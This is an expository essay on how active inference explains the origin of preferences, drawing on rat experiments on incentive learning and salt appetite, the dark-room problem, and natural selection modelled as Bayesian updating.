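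Pezzulo and colleagues build this model in layers, starting with reflexes. Food on the tongue produces a taste that the brain had not predicted. The prediction error travels up to a level that predicts further tastes and the bodily sensations of eating, and the salivary reflex fulfils those predictions. An animal can do this without learning, but only when the food is already in its mouth.

Pavlovian learning extends the reflex to new triggers without changing the response. If a bell rings before several meals, the animal's model comes to include the bell in the sequence of events that ends with food. The animal then predicts the sensations of eating when it hears the bell alone, and salivates.

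Habitual control lets an animal acquire new actions. Suppose the animal learns that the bell that signals food rings whenever it moves its hand. It then predicts the feeling of its hand moving as part of the sequence that leads to food. Motor reflexes carry out the movement, because in active inference a limb moves to fulfil a prediction about where it will be. The animal now has an action that serves its need for food but has no innate connection with eating.

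At the goal-directed level, the agent predicts what would follow from each option and chooses the one whose outcomes come closest to those it prefers. For example, a restaurant sign indicates which sequence of events applies, and the agent compares going in with walking past. The goal-directed level puts the choice into effect by adjusting the precision of prediction errors at the level below.

Pezzulo and colleagues place habits and goals on one continuum, whereas psychologists usually treat them as products of separate systems that compete or cooperate. When a stimulus reliably calls for the same action, the higher levels of the model add complexity without improving accuracy, so minimising free energy removes their influence. Pezzulo and colleagues use this to explain why heavily trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. The higher levels may still predict that the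 food will be worthless, but the lower level has become too precise for them to override.

Pezzulo and colleagues use mostly diagrams and everyday examples to show how a need for glucose could lead to an arm movement through the hierarchy. Their maze simulation addresses the activity of dopamine neurons, not how a bodily need acquires an external goal. They also argue that goals can become independent of the needs behind them. A person may look for a fancy restaurant without being hungry, and a gambler may pursue a harmful goal. They attribute such behaviour to priors high in the hierarchy, which are learned under constraints from the basic drives. This leaves unclear whether the person's preferences have changed or only the person's beliefs about how to satisfy them.

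### Learning the likelihood and learning the preference

An agent can start to seek something new without any change in its preferences, by learning which states produce the outcomes it already prefers. This learning changes the likelihood, $P(o|s)$. Experience can also change the preference distribution itself, $P(o|C)$. The two kinds of learning can produce the same behaviour for a long time.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, describe the version with fixed preferences in an appendix on "reward learning". The modeller gives the highest preferred probability to the observations that count as rewards and then leaves that distribution alone. The agent treats a reward as one more piece of sensory data and learns how likely each state is to produce it. It keeps a table $\mathbf{a}$ of Dirichlet counts, with a row for each outcome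 and a column for each state, and updates the table at the end of each trial:

$$\mathbf{a} \leftarrow \mathbf{a} + \sum_{\tau=0}^{T} o_\tau \otimes Q(s_\tau\,|\,o_{0:T})$$

Here $o_\tau$ is the outcome at time $\tau$, and $Q(s_\tau|o_{0:T})$ is the agent's belief, after the whole trial, about the state it was in at that time. The symbol $\otimes$ means that one count is divided among the states in proportion to that belief. If the agent is 80 per cent sure that it found food in one place and 20 per cent sure that it was another, the meal adds 0.8 to the first place's column and 0.2 to the second's. Da Costa and colleagues warn that an agent which misjudges its state will put its counts in the wrong column and may never learn the true likelihood. The counts also record how much evidence the agent has. One meal in two visits gives the same estimate as 50 in 100, but the agent is more certain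 of the estimate with the larger tally.

Suppose the woman leaves the cabin for a village with two inns, one of which has a lamp over the door. Her glucose can be low, right or high, and her fixed preference gives these levels probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. She has no preference about lamps. She knows that a meal raises her glucose by one level, but not where she is likely to get one. For each inn, she starts with a count of one for a meal and one for no meal, so each seems to offer a 50 per cent chance of a meal, and she chooses between them at random.

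She then tries each inn on eight evenings. She gets a meal on seven of them at the inn with the lamp and on one at the dark inn. With the starting counts included, the chance of a meal is now 8 in 10 at the lit inn and 2 in 10 at the dark one. When her glucose is low, a meal would bring it to the right level, which she prefers by a factor of 18, or 2.89 nats. The probability of a meal is 0.6 higher at the lit inn, so its expected free energy is 0.6 × 2.89, or 1.73 nats, lower. The expected information gain is the same for both plans, because the chance of a meal at one inn equals the chance of no meal at the other. Under a softmax over the scores, she walks towards the lamp 85 per cent of the time.

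The three numbers in her preference distribution have not changed, although an observer might conclude that she has acquired a taste for lamps. On an evening when her glucose is already right, a meal would push it too high. If she has to enter one of the inns anyway, the same counts and preferences now favour the dark one without any new experience, and she chooses the one with the lamp only 15 per cent of the time.

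Suppose instead that her visits had taught her nothing about meals but had changed her preferences, making the sight of a lamp 1.73 nats more attractive than its absence. She would still choose the lit inn 85 per cent of the time when hungry, but she would choose it just as often when full. Changing the agent's need without giving it new experience therefore shows whether it has learned about the world or acquired a new preference, at least in an agent this simple.

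A cue can also attract an agent because it is informative. In the maze that Pezzulo and colleagues simulate, a cue indicates which arm contains the reward. If the agent does not know where the reward is, it has a reason to visit the cue first, even if it has no preference for the cue itself. This attraction comes from epistemic value and disappears once the agent knows which arm to enter.

The name "reward learning" can obscure this. If a modeller describes the woman by her preferences over places, her reward function has changed, because the lit inn now has a higher value. If the modeller uses her preferences over glucose instead, only her beliefs have changed. Da Costa and colleagues note that the same learning can also consist of learning which actions lead to rewarding states. The counts are then in a different part of the model, but the preferences still don't change.

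### What a genome can specify

If the likelihood is learned from experience, only the preferences over bodily outcomes have to be inherited. That helps, because it is hard to see how genes could specify much else. A child forms concepts of bread, mother and money after birth, in a brain whose detailed wiring depends on what the child encounters. To specify a preference for any of these, genes would need some way to connect it to a concept that does not yet exist.

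Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares the problem to one in artificial neural networks, where researchers find it hard to scan a trained network and locate its learned concept of a tree. It is similarly hard for genes to specify the location of the concept of death, which probably does not form at a predictable place in the brain. Turner infers that genes cannot make people afraid of death by building a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear, and that evolution therefore cannot have hard-coded many human values and biases.

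Rough estimates of the information involved also make it unlikely that genes list adult desires one by one. A comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay that criticises Turner's wider theory from the standpoint of behaviour genetics, estimates that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions. The comment also compares about 25,000 genes with some 100 trillion synapses. These estimates are loose, and a short program can produce a long output.

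Turner's argument depends on a concept being accessible to the genome only through its location in the brain. One critic replied that the genome could use examples instead. It might encode a compressed sketch of a few trees, and a mechanism in the grown brain could then detect which neurons respond most strongly to them. The critic offered this as a deliberately simple illustration. It shows that "inaccessible" is too strong a claim about what is possible, but it is little evidence of what evolution did.

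Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argued that Turner had overlooked control systems older than the brain. Organisms without brains already used these chemical and cellular systems to find food, avoid danger and reproduce. Evolution could therefore connect the newly evolved cortex to the older circuits, whose variables reach it as interoceptive signals, without having to find the concept of food in the cortex. Kulveit's example is a fixed prior on the variable "hunger", set to "not being hungry". The older circuits determine what counts as hunger, and learning builds everything else around that variable, including an interest in things that relieve hunger.

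The village example divides the work in the same way, since the woman inherited her preference over glucose levels but learned about the lamp from eight visits to each inn. Kulveit's reply is compatible with much of Turner's conclusion, because neither of them claims that genes specify lamps or inns directly. They disagree about how much evolution can achieve through variables that the body already computes. Kulveit thinks these variables make sex and love for one's family fairly easy to specify. Someone who replied to him doubted that they help much with love for family, but added that relatives are usually close enough for the senses to detect, so genes might not need a learned concept of them.

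Some human goals fit the scheme easily. A child with fixed preferences for warmth and satiety could learn to seek her mother, who provides both. For her attachment to continue when she is warm and fed, she would need another inherited preference, perhaps for touch, or a change in her existing preferences. Curiosity doesn't require a preference about any bodily variable, because active inference already assigns epistemic value to actions expected to provide information.

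The fear of a painless death is harder to explain. Being dead produces no interoceptive signal, and an agent that adds up penalties for unwanted bodily states would stop accumulating them when it died. Its score would not count against death unless the modeller included death as an outcome to avoid. People also go on hunger strike and leave money to causes whose success they will never see. One possible explanation is that the thought of a good cause produces a pleasant bodily feeling now. Because any goal could be called bodily in this way, a researcher would have to measure the feeling separately and show that people abandon the cause when it is absent.

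### Rats that have to taste the food first

Kulveit's reply implies that an animal's interest in food should change with its bodily state, as the woman's choice at the inns changed once she was full. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine had already tested something close to this in rats, though they were studying how hunger and thirst control learned actions, not testing active inference. Byrnes's *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* compares their work with a later study of salt that seems to contradict it.

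In one experiment, hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices, so that the rats could learn nothing during the test. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although an animal that knew sugar water relieves thirst should have favoured the lever.

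Other rats had received sugar water and pellets beforehand, without working for them. Those that received them while hungry behaved like the rats in the main experiment. Those that received them while thirsty later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. The rats seem to have needed to drink sugar water while thirsty before thirst could affect their choice. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning.

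The same thing happens when a need goes away. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports a replication in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for pellets, and some were then tested when no longer deprived of food. They pressed about as much as hungry rats unless they had eaten the pellets in the non-deprived state between training and testing, in which case they pressed less. The size of this effect depended on how long the rats had trained, and after extended training it appeared reliably only when they had more experience of the pellets in the non-deprived state.

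Balleine and Dickinson found a similar result with illness. In a series of studies, they made rats ill after the rats had drunk sucrose, and only those that tasted the sucrose again afterwards worked less for it. Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to buy more watermelon, and felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the stalls.

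These results count against the simplest version of the fixed-preference account. An agent built like the woman at the inns would have changed its behaviour at once. Pezzulo and colleagues also cannot explain the rats' persistence entirely by overtraining, because moderately trained rats need the new experience too. Once they have had it, they change how much they press without any further practice at the lever, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the food all along and lacked only the knowledge of what it was worth in their new state.

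The rat might fill that gap by acquiring a preference for pellets that depends on its hunger. Or its preferences might stay fixed while it learns a likelihood, in this case how pellets affect a hungry body and a full one. To narrow this down, an experimenter could train full rats, make them hungry, and let them taste pellets that drain from the stomach before being digested. If those rats later pressed more, learning about glucose could not be the cause. The cause might still be a new preference for pellets, or a fixed preference for a pleasant taste together with a learned expectation of getting it.

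Incentive learning also has exceptions. When the experimenters diluted the sugar water, thirsty rats worked for it without first having drunk it while thirsty, possibly because it tasted like the plain water they had drunk when thirsty all their lives. In a separate study of the opposite change, from thirst to hunger, rats pressed more for sucrose than for salt water without having tasted either while hungry.

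### Rats that want salt at once

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a much faster change. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then the rat received a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by a sucrose solution, and a third by nothing. The rats soon turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed against the opposite wall.

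After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the effects of severe sodium deficiency. As far as the researchers knew, the rats had never been in this state. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. When the salt solution returned later that day, signs of pleasure such as licking the paws were 40 times as frequent as before, and signs of disgust fell by more than half.

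The rats drank 20.67 millilitres of a weaker salt solution when they had free access to it overnight, up from 2.67 in their normal state. After five days with salt available, they were no longer deficient and the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a factor $\kappa$ that represents the current state of the brain's motivational circuits. Their model adds $\ln \kappa$ to the value that the rat has learned for the cue. Normally $\kappa$ is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the learned value is unchanged. If the lever has a learned value of −2, it becomes attractive once $\kappa$ exceeds about 7.4. Multiplying the learned value by a larger $\kappa$ would instead have made the lever more repellent. The equivalent step in active inference is to add $\ln \kappa$ to an outcome's log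 preference, which multiplies the outcome's preferred probability by $\kappa$ before the distribution is rescaled.

But a preference that never changes could also produce the reversal. A rat that prefers a certain level of sodium should seek salt when it has too little and avoid it when it has enough, just as the woman avoided the lamp when she was full. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models sodium appetite in this way. Its simulated rats have a fixed set point and drink less as they approach it, and any salt that takes them past it produces a negative prediction error. So the rats' preference over sodium levels may have stayed the same even though their preference over tastes changed within a day. Whether a modeller reports a new preference depends on whether the model includes tastes or sodium levels as outcomes.

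The result also fits Kulveit's account of what genes can do. Taste receptors and the hormones that signal sodium deficiency are in predictable places in the body, so inherited circuits can connect them without a learned concept of salt. The lever was new, so the rats had to learn what it predicted. Earlier work with flavours had shown the same combination of inherited circuits and learned predictions. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, sodium-deficient rats consumed a bitter or sour liquid that had once accompanied salt, even if they had never tasted salt while deficient.

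Salt may be a special case, however. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only food its researchers know of that can either punish or reward an animal, depending on its bodily state. They recorded from dopamine neurons in rats and found that the taste of salt normally lowered activity below baseline. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks larger than those they had previously seen for sucrose. Byrnes also raises the possibility, which he thinks less likely, that the rats generalised from experience after all, since ordinary feed contains some salt and they may sometimes have been slightly short of it.

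The difference between salt and sugar cannot fully explain the conflicting results because, as Robinson and Berridge point out, sodium-deficient rats in some earlier studies failed to work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. Their own rats did not have to work, because the lever appeared and the liquid followed. Byrnes suggests that the results differ because of delay. He proposes that inherited circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to predictions of an imminent taste, and that these predictions fade quickly when an animal has to do several things first. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, after about eight seconds, whereas rats in the incentive-learning experiments had to press a lever, walk to a food tray and open its flap.

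Balleine's own experiments with rats support this. Full rats that had not previously eaten the food while full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap, so the change in hunger affected only the action closest to the food. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues, in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, also separate the two kinds of motivation by their dependence on dopamine. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped a food cue from increasing either the rats' approach to the food or their work for it.

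A bodily need may increase an action that has never satisfied it, as a 1983 experiment shows. In Byrnes's simplified description, rats lived with one door that led to salt water and another that led to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water, and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, the arrangement was reversed. The experimenters then made the rats sodium-deficient, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever. Sodium deficiency increased pressing equally in both groups, even though one group's lever had only ever given access to plain water. An agent with a fixed preference for sodium and an accurate likelihood would have pressed more if its lever had given access to salt. These rats behaved as if the cage itself made them expect salt and that expectation made them press the lever, regardless of which door it had opened.

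## Natural selection as a source of preferences

As far as anyone knew, the rats that ran to the salt lever had never been short of sodium before. If they had not learned to want salt when they were short of it, they must have inherited either the preference or the circuits that produce it. Writers on active inference often name natural selection as the source of such preferences, usually in passing. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* lists aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar among the prior beliefs that selection can supply. Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020), in *Losing Ourselves*, attribute the strength of an organism's expectations about its own body to "phylogenetically endowed high precision", meaning precision inherited from its ancestors. The fullest discussion of the idea comes from a dispute about why animals don't sit still in the dark.

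### The dark-room problem

An agent that acts to minimise surprise should find the most predictable place it can, such as a dark, silent room, and stay there, yet people and animals do not do this. The example of the woman in the cabin raised a milder version of this problem, because her beliefs made a cold cabin less surprising than a warm one.

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, argues that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. A dark room minimises the entropy of sensations, which measures how varied they are. An agent minimises its average surprise under its own model, and that can be high in a dark room.

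Suppose the woman's model gives darkness and silence a probability of 1 per cent and divides the other 99 per cent equally among four scenes of village life. In a dark room her sensations never change, so their entropy is zero, but her surprise is 4.61 nats at each moment. In the village, where she meets the four scenes equally often, the entropy rises to 1.39 nats but her average surprise falls to 1.40 nats, so she leaves the room. A cave beetle whose model gives darkness a probability of 99 per cent would stay, because its surprise there is only 0.01 nats. Friston notes that some animals are adapted to caves, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might also expect long periods in the dark.

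Friston admits that this reply is close to a tautology. Agents that live in dark rooms can exist only if something can survive there, and he compares this to saying that fit organisms are the ones that survive. Thornton, the information theorist, thinks the theory then permits too much. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. A pink elephant comes onto the pitch and appears in the camera picture as a pink blob. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of it. Another expects blobs and does nothing. A third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth knows about football, recognises the elephant and flees.

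Clark, the philosopher, answers that such robots would be subject to selection, and Friston agrees that the one with the lowest average free energy would survive. But Clark adds that someone has to specify the robots' niche and the period over which to average. Many species share a woodland, and he cannot see what would make one of them the optimal inhabitant. Friston suggests ranking them by their average surprise. That ranking would measure how predictable each animal's sensations are, but not how many offspring it has. A mule's sensations can be as predictable as a horse's, though mules are almost always sterile. Clark concludes that the "explanatory burden then shifts" to how we became creatures that don't expect dark rooms.

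### Expectations in place of desires

Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), direct the objection at predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the brain's basic task is to minimise prediction errors. They argue that hunger does not solve the problem, because a person lying in a dark room could predict very accurately that she will get hungrier and then die. Curiosity is a better answer to the objection. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), reply that an agent which minimises error over the long term will explore, and in active inference epistemic value leads agents to do so. But epistemic value disappears once the agent has nothing left to learn, so it does not explain why people replay songs they know by heart.

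Sun and Firestone accept that an agent that predicts it will not stay in dark rooms would leave them, but they object that such predictions can explain anything. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. The psychologist B. F. Skinner said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, and Noam Chomsky replied that reinforcement, used this way, explained nothing. Sun and Firestone think that self-prediction is likewise either false or trivially true.

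Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* that agents make optimistic predictions and then act to fulfil them. Even during a famine, the body predicts that it will have enough glucose, and this prediction drives the search for food. Some of these predictions have innately high precision, while others gain precision through habit or from other people. A hunger striker, for example, temporarily gives an ideological expectation more precision than the expectation of being fed. *Controlled Optimism* also argues that the theory is easy to test once the organism, its niche and its initial expectations are defined.

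In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object that a prediction is optimistic only in relation to what somebody wants. They imagine a room with a drip that supplies nutrients and a thermostat that keeps the temperature right. This room would satisfy every bodily expectation, but people would still want to leave. They also don't think evolution can define what counts as optimistic, since an ascetic may look forward to a day of solitary meditation instead of a feast. Finally, people often predict things they hope to prevent. An agent that simply fulfilled its predictions would drink too much if it expected to, but a person with the same expectation may take less cash to the bar.

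Active inference can account for the drinker because it separates predicted outcomes from preferred ones. He might give a drunken night a predicted probability of 0.8 and a preferred probability of 0.05, then leave his cash at home to bring the two closer. But the preferred distribution then functions as a desire, as Sun and Firestone suspected. A theory may contain desires as long as it can explain where they come from. The ascetic's case shows that selection did not directly set every adult goal, but it may still have set some. The reply by Van de Cruys and colleagues does not settle whether it did, because its tests begin only after someone has supplied the initial expectations.

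### A density over states is not yet a preference

Two claims about natural selection and preferences are easily confused. The descriptive claim, familiar from the physics-based account, is that an observer can write a probability density over the limited set of states in which surviving organisms are found. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, rely on the descriptive claim when they relate preferences to a system's "characteristic outcomes". The causal claim is that selection built such a density into the organism, which now uses it to choose what to do.

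The descriptive claim can be true of animals that have no preference. Suppose that 1,000 insects choose at random each evening between a crevice and an exposed leaf, and that one night a frost kills every insect on a leaf. In the morning about 500 insects are alive, all in crevices. An observer could write a density that gives crevices a probability of 1 and call it the insects' preference. But that evening the survivors choose at random again, and about half settle on leaves. The frost determined where the observer found living insects, but it did not change what any insect was inclined to do.

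Selection could change the insects' inclination to choose crevices only if they differed in how often they chose them and their offspring inherited the difference. Each frost would then leave more crevice-seekers among the parents of the next generation. An experimenter could test for this by raising the offspring where there has never been a frost. If they still head for crevices, neither their own experience nor recent deaths can explain it.

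Even that result would not show that the insects prefer crevices as an outcome. They might have inherited a rule such as "move away from light", which leads them to crevices without any representation of a good resting place. To test this, the experimenter could light the crevices and darken the leaves. Insects that follow the rule would go to the leaves, while insects that prefer enclosed spaces would still go to the crevices despite the light. Klein (2020) points out more generally in *Predictive Processing* that capturing a phenomenon in precise mathematics does not show that one has found its mechanism.

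### Selection in the form of Bayes' rule

The causal claim does have a mechanism to offer, and its mathematics closely resembles that of learning. Suppose a population contains several inherited variants, where variant $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population and leaves $w_i$ offspring per parent. The replicator equation gives its share in the next generation:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,w_i}{\sum_j p_j\,w_j}$$

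Bayes' rule has the same form. To update a hypothesis $h_i$ on data $d$, a reasoner multiplies its prior probability by its likelihood and divides by the total:

$$P(h_i|d) = \frac{P(h_i)\,P(d|h_i)}{\sum_j P(h_j)\,P(d|h_j)}$$

In Bayesian terms, a variant's current share of the population corresponds to the prior, its fitness to the likelihood, and its share in the next generation to the posterior. Fitness can serve as the likelihood even though it is a number of offspring and not a probability, because only relative fitness matters, and multiplying every fitness by the same constant leaves the shares unchanged.

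Suppose that 10 per cent of a population inherit a set point of 38 °C for body temperature and the rest inherit one of 37 °C. An infection spreads that warmer bodies resist better, so the warmer animals leave 1.2 times as many offspring as the others. After one generation, their share of the population is 0.12/1.02, or 11.8 per cent. The ratio of warmer to cooler animals grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, so after ten generations it has risen from 1 to 9 to 6.19 to 9, and the warmer animals make up about 41 per cent of the population.

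Over those ten generations the population's average set point, its "belief", rises from 37.1 °C to 37.4 °C, although every animal defends either 37 °C or 38 °C throughout its life. An animal's own readings must not revise its set point, but Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, in *The evolution of brain architectures for predictive coding and Active Inference*, suggest that slower updating over evolutionary time lets organisms "learn their preferences". In this example, that learning happens across the lineage, and each animal is born with the resulting set point.

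The correspondence also helps to explain what selection favours when conditions vary. Selection multiplies fitnesses across generations, much as Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods across observations. In an annual species, for example, a bold variant might leave 1.8 offspring in a wet year and 0.5 in a dry one, while a cautious variant always leaves one. If wet and dry years alternate, the bold variant has the higher average, 1.15, but its numbers are multiplied by 0.9 every two years and fall to 35 per cent of their starting level after twenty. An inherited preference for avoiding risk can therefore spread even when it lowers the average number of offspring.

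Other features of evolution fit the analogy less well. If no animal has a set point of 39 °C, the frequency of that variant will stay at zero until a mutation produces it, however useful it would be. In a small population, chance can eliminate the 38 °C variant before it spreads, and Bayes' rule has no counterpart to this. Fitness may also depend on how common a variant is. If the infection dies out as resistant animals become more common, their advantage shrinks, as if the likelihood of a hypothesis depended on its prior probability.

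In *Can natural selection encode Bayesian priors?* (2017), Ramírez and Marshall studied whether this process can give individual organisms accurate priors. In their simulations, each individual inherited a prior estimate of an event's probability and updated it with noisy cues from the environment. Individuals with more accurate final estimates had more offspring. Over many generations, the inherited priors became accurate.

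That is good evidence that selection can store a belief about the world when accuracy increases fitness, but it may not always do so. Hoffman and Singh (2012) report that in evolutionary games, perceptual systems tuned only to fitness routinely outcompete those tuned to the truth. Selection for fitness differs even more from selection for accuracy in the case of preferences, because a preference has no true value to approach. If the population's preferred temperature moves towards 38 °C, it does so because animals that defend 38 °C have more offspring, regardless of how often their ancestors were at that temperature.

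Friston and colleagues developed the correspondence much further in *A Variational Synthesis of Evolutionary and Developmental Dynamics* (2023). In their account, an organism uses a generative model to infer the state of its surroundings, while natural selection learns the model's parameters over many generations. They express a lineage's fitness as accumulating along the paths its members take through life. The paper presents a mathematical framework and leaves simulations for later work. It shows how inherited preferences could fit into a single theory of learning and evolution, but it does not derive any particular preference or test whether an organism's preferences match its characteristic states.

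### Simulations of inherited rewards

Computer scientists had already simulated inherited preferences, though they used reinforcement learning and called them rewards or evaluations. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), Ackley and Littman put simulated creatures in a 100-by-100 grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The first evaluated how good the creature's current situation was and stayed fixed for life. The second chose actions and changed as the creature learned to reach situations that the first network rated more highly.

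The experimenters set no target for the evaluation network. Creatures reproduced if they gathered enough energy, and those that inherited a liking for plants learned to approach them, ate more and had more offspring. Populations that combined evolution with learning generally lasted longer than populations with only one of the two. Ackley and Littman also noticed that good inborn behaviour could shield a bad evaluation from selection. If a creature avoids predators from birth, it loses little by inheriting a network that rates predators highly, because it seldom gets close enough for the rating to matter.

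In the simulation, the inherited evaluation was a separate part of the creature that varied and guided learning, so these results support the causal claim in a way that a recording of an animal's usual states cannot. Shielding also shows that inferring preferences from behaviour can be misleading, since a population can avoid predators for generations while its evaluation of them deteriorates.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto asked which rewards a designer should give an agent if the only aim is to maximise its fitness. They gave each of a large set of candidate reward functions to learning agents, then scored the agents' lifetimes on a separate measure of fitness. They did not simulate a breeding population.

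One of their experiments used a small grid with food in one place and water in another. Fitness counted only the time the agent spent not hungry, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. The most successful reward function also penalised thirst. In another experiment, agents could open boxes, but the boxes held no food for the first half of the agents' lives. The best reward functions encouraged the agents to open boxes anyway, so they had mastered the skill by the time the food appeared.

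An agent that already understood its world would not have needed the penalty for thirst, because it could have worked out that drinking would allow it to eat. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, apply similar reasoning to real animals when they ask why evolution did not give us a utility function over offspring alone. They answer that a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for an animal, but only the animal can find out where today's food is. The animal therefore inherits a preference for food and combines it with what it learns about where food is.

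An inherited preference need not be as strong as the total effect of its object on fitness. Suppose that eating a fruit is worth five units of reproductive success to an animal, three from sugar and two from a vitamin that it cannot detect. If the animal already values energy and knows that the fruit contains sugar, an additional liking for the taste should be worth only the vitamin's two units. With a liking worth five, the animal would count the sugar twice and might pass up a better food. To work out what an animal should prefer, a researcher therefore needs to know what the animal understands as well as how much each food contributes to its fitness.

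### What ancestors did often and what helped them

The main objection to treating the phenotype as a set of preferences is that how often an outcome occurs is different from how valuable it is. Gershman and Daw questioned equating probability with utility in *Perception, Action and Utility* (2012). Mating, for example, takes up very little of most animals' time, but a sexually reproducing animal that never mates leaves no descendants.

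Suppose an animal's ancestors spent 60 per cent of their time feeding, 39.9 per cent resting and 0.1 per cent mating. If the animal's preferences copied these frequencies, mating would carry a penalty of 6.9 nats and feeding one of 0.5. An animal that chose the outcome with the smallest penalty would never mate.

Active inference partly solves this problem, because minimising risk means matching the whole preferred distribution. An animal that matched its ancestors' frequencies exactly would spend 0.1 per cent of its time mating and have a risk of zero. But it would have almost no incentive to mate. If it stopped mating and divided that time between feeding and resting in the usual proportions, its risk would rise by only 0.001 nats. Moving 10 per cent of its time from feeding to resting would raise the risk by 0.020 nats. Resting too much would therefore take the animal much further from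 its preferences than never mating, although never mating would reduce its fitness far more.

The preference could instead depend on context. An animal's ancestors may have mated rarely overall but nearly always when they met a willing partner in the breeding season. If the preferred probability of mating in that situation is 0.9, mating carries a penalty of 0.1 nats and declining carries a penalty of 2.3 nats. A context-dependent preference is more plausible than a single distribution for the whole of life, but it explains only why animals mate once they have met, not why one would leave its feeding ground to look for a partner, since meeting one is also rare.

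Another reply is to count lives instead of hours. Most animals in a generation may die without reproducing, but every ancestor of a living animal reproduced at least once, so reproduction has a frequency of 100 per cent per life among ancestors. But so does hunger, and so does injury, and most ancestors also carried parasites. A preference that copied ancestral lives would include hunger, injury and parasites along with whatever helped the ancestors to reproduce.

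The frequency of a state or behaviour among ancestors is not, on its own, evidence of its value. The replicator equation suggests comparing it with the frequency among animals that left no descendants, because selection depends on differences between the two groups. If all ancestors were hungry, but so were all the animals that left no descendants, the ratio between the two frequencies is 1 and selection has no difference in hunger to act on. If a certain courtship display occurred in 80 per cent of ancestral lives and 20 per cent of the others, the ratio is 4. Even a high ratio could mislead, since healthy animals might display more and also have more young for other reasons.

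In the dialogue, Friston gives a more ambitious reply, which treats fitness and low free energy as the same quantity. Friston and colleagues note that some researchers already do this. In this view, agents that keep their free energy low over a lifetime ensure their adaptive fitness, for example by avoiding surprising encounters with predators. That example concerns survival, where fitness and low free energy do tend to go together. They differ in Pacific salmon, which spend years growing, spawn once and die soon afterwards. Selection has favoured spawning even though it takes the salmon's body out of the range in which it can survive.

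One could reply that the relevant surprise belongs to the salmon's lineage, which persists even though the fish does not. This makes the equation of fitness with low free energy easier to defend, but the equation then no longer shows what an individual salmon prefers. A variant that neither expected nor sought to spawn could live as it expected to, and so have no risk by its own standard. It would still disappear within a generation. Some further fact about reproduction must determine which of the many possible self-fulfilling expectations spread.

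A simpler solution is to drop the idea that preferences copy the frequencies of ancestral states. Selection could give an animal any distribution that led its ancestors to have more offspring, including one in which the preferred probability of mating is much higher than the share of time spent on it. The mathematics of active inference allows this, and it agrees with the simulations by Ackley and Littman and by Singh and colleagues. But calling the preference an expectation then explains very little. The animal prefers mating because mating gave its ancestors offspring, not because it or they had good reason to expect mating, and the modeller records the resulting preference as a probability. Selection is still a plausible source of preferences on this view, but the characteristic states of a phenotype are only a rough guide to what those preferences are.

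A density over typical states and a density chosen for its effect on fitness agree well for the variables that first suggested the idea, such as core temperature. A mammal's core temperature is usually near 37 °C, and values far from it are both rare and dangerous, so the two densities will have similar means, though not necessarily the same precision. They agree because constant regulation makes the beneficial state the usual one. There is no reason to expect the same agreement when the beneficial event is brief, demanding or hard to achieve.

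### Inherited preferences in a changed environment

A preference that spread because of its past effects can persist after it stops having those effects. Researchers can then see which features of an outcome the animal inherited a preference for.

In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), the biologist Niko Tinbergen described an oystercatcher that tried to brood a giant artificial egg in preference to one of normal size. Suppose that real oystercatcher eggs have an average length of 5.7 centimetres with a standard deviation of 0.3. A normal prior with those values would give a 9-centimetre egg a penalty of about 60 nats, because it lies eleven standard deviations from the mean. The bird's choice makes more sense if it inherited a tendency to favour the larger of two eggs. No bird ever laid an egg large enough to make that tendency harmful, so there was no selection for an upper limit.

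A defender of the phenotype account could say that the bird prefers a healthy egg, which is a hidden state, and takes size as evidence of health. Its preference might then be ordinary and its inherited likelihood mistaken, and its choice of egg cannot rule this out. But the inherited likelihood would still have to favour sizes that no ancestor had met, so a record of what ancestors usually saw would not predict the bird's choice.

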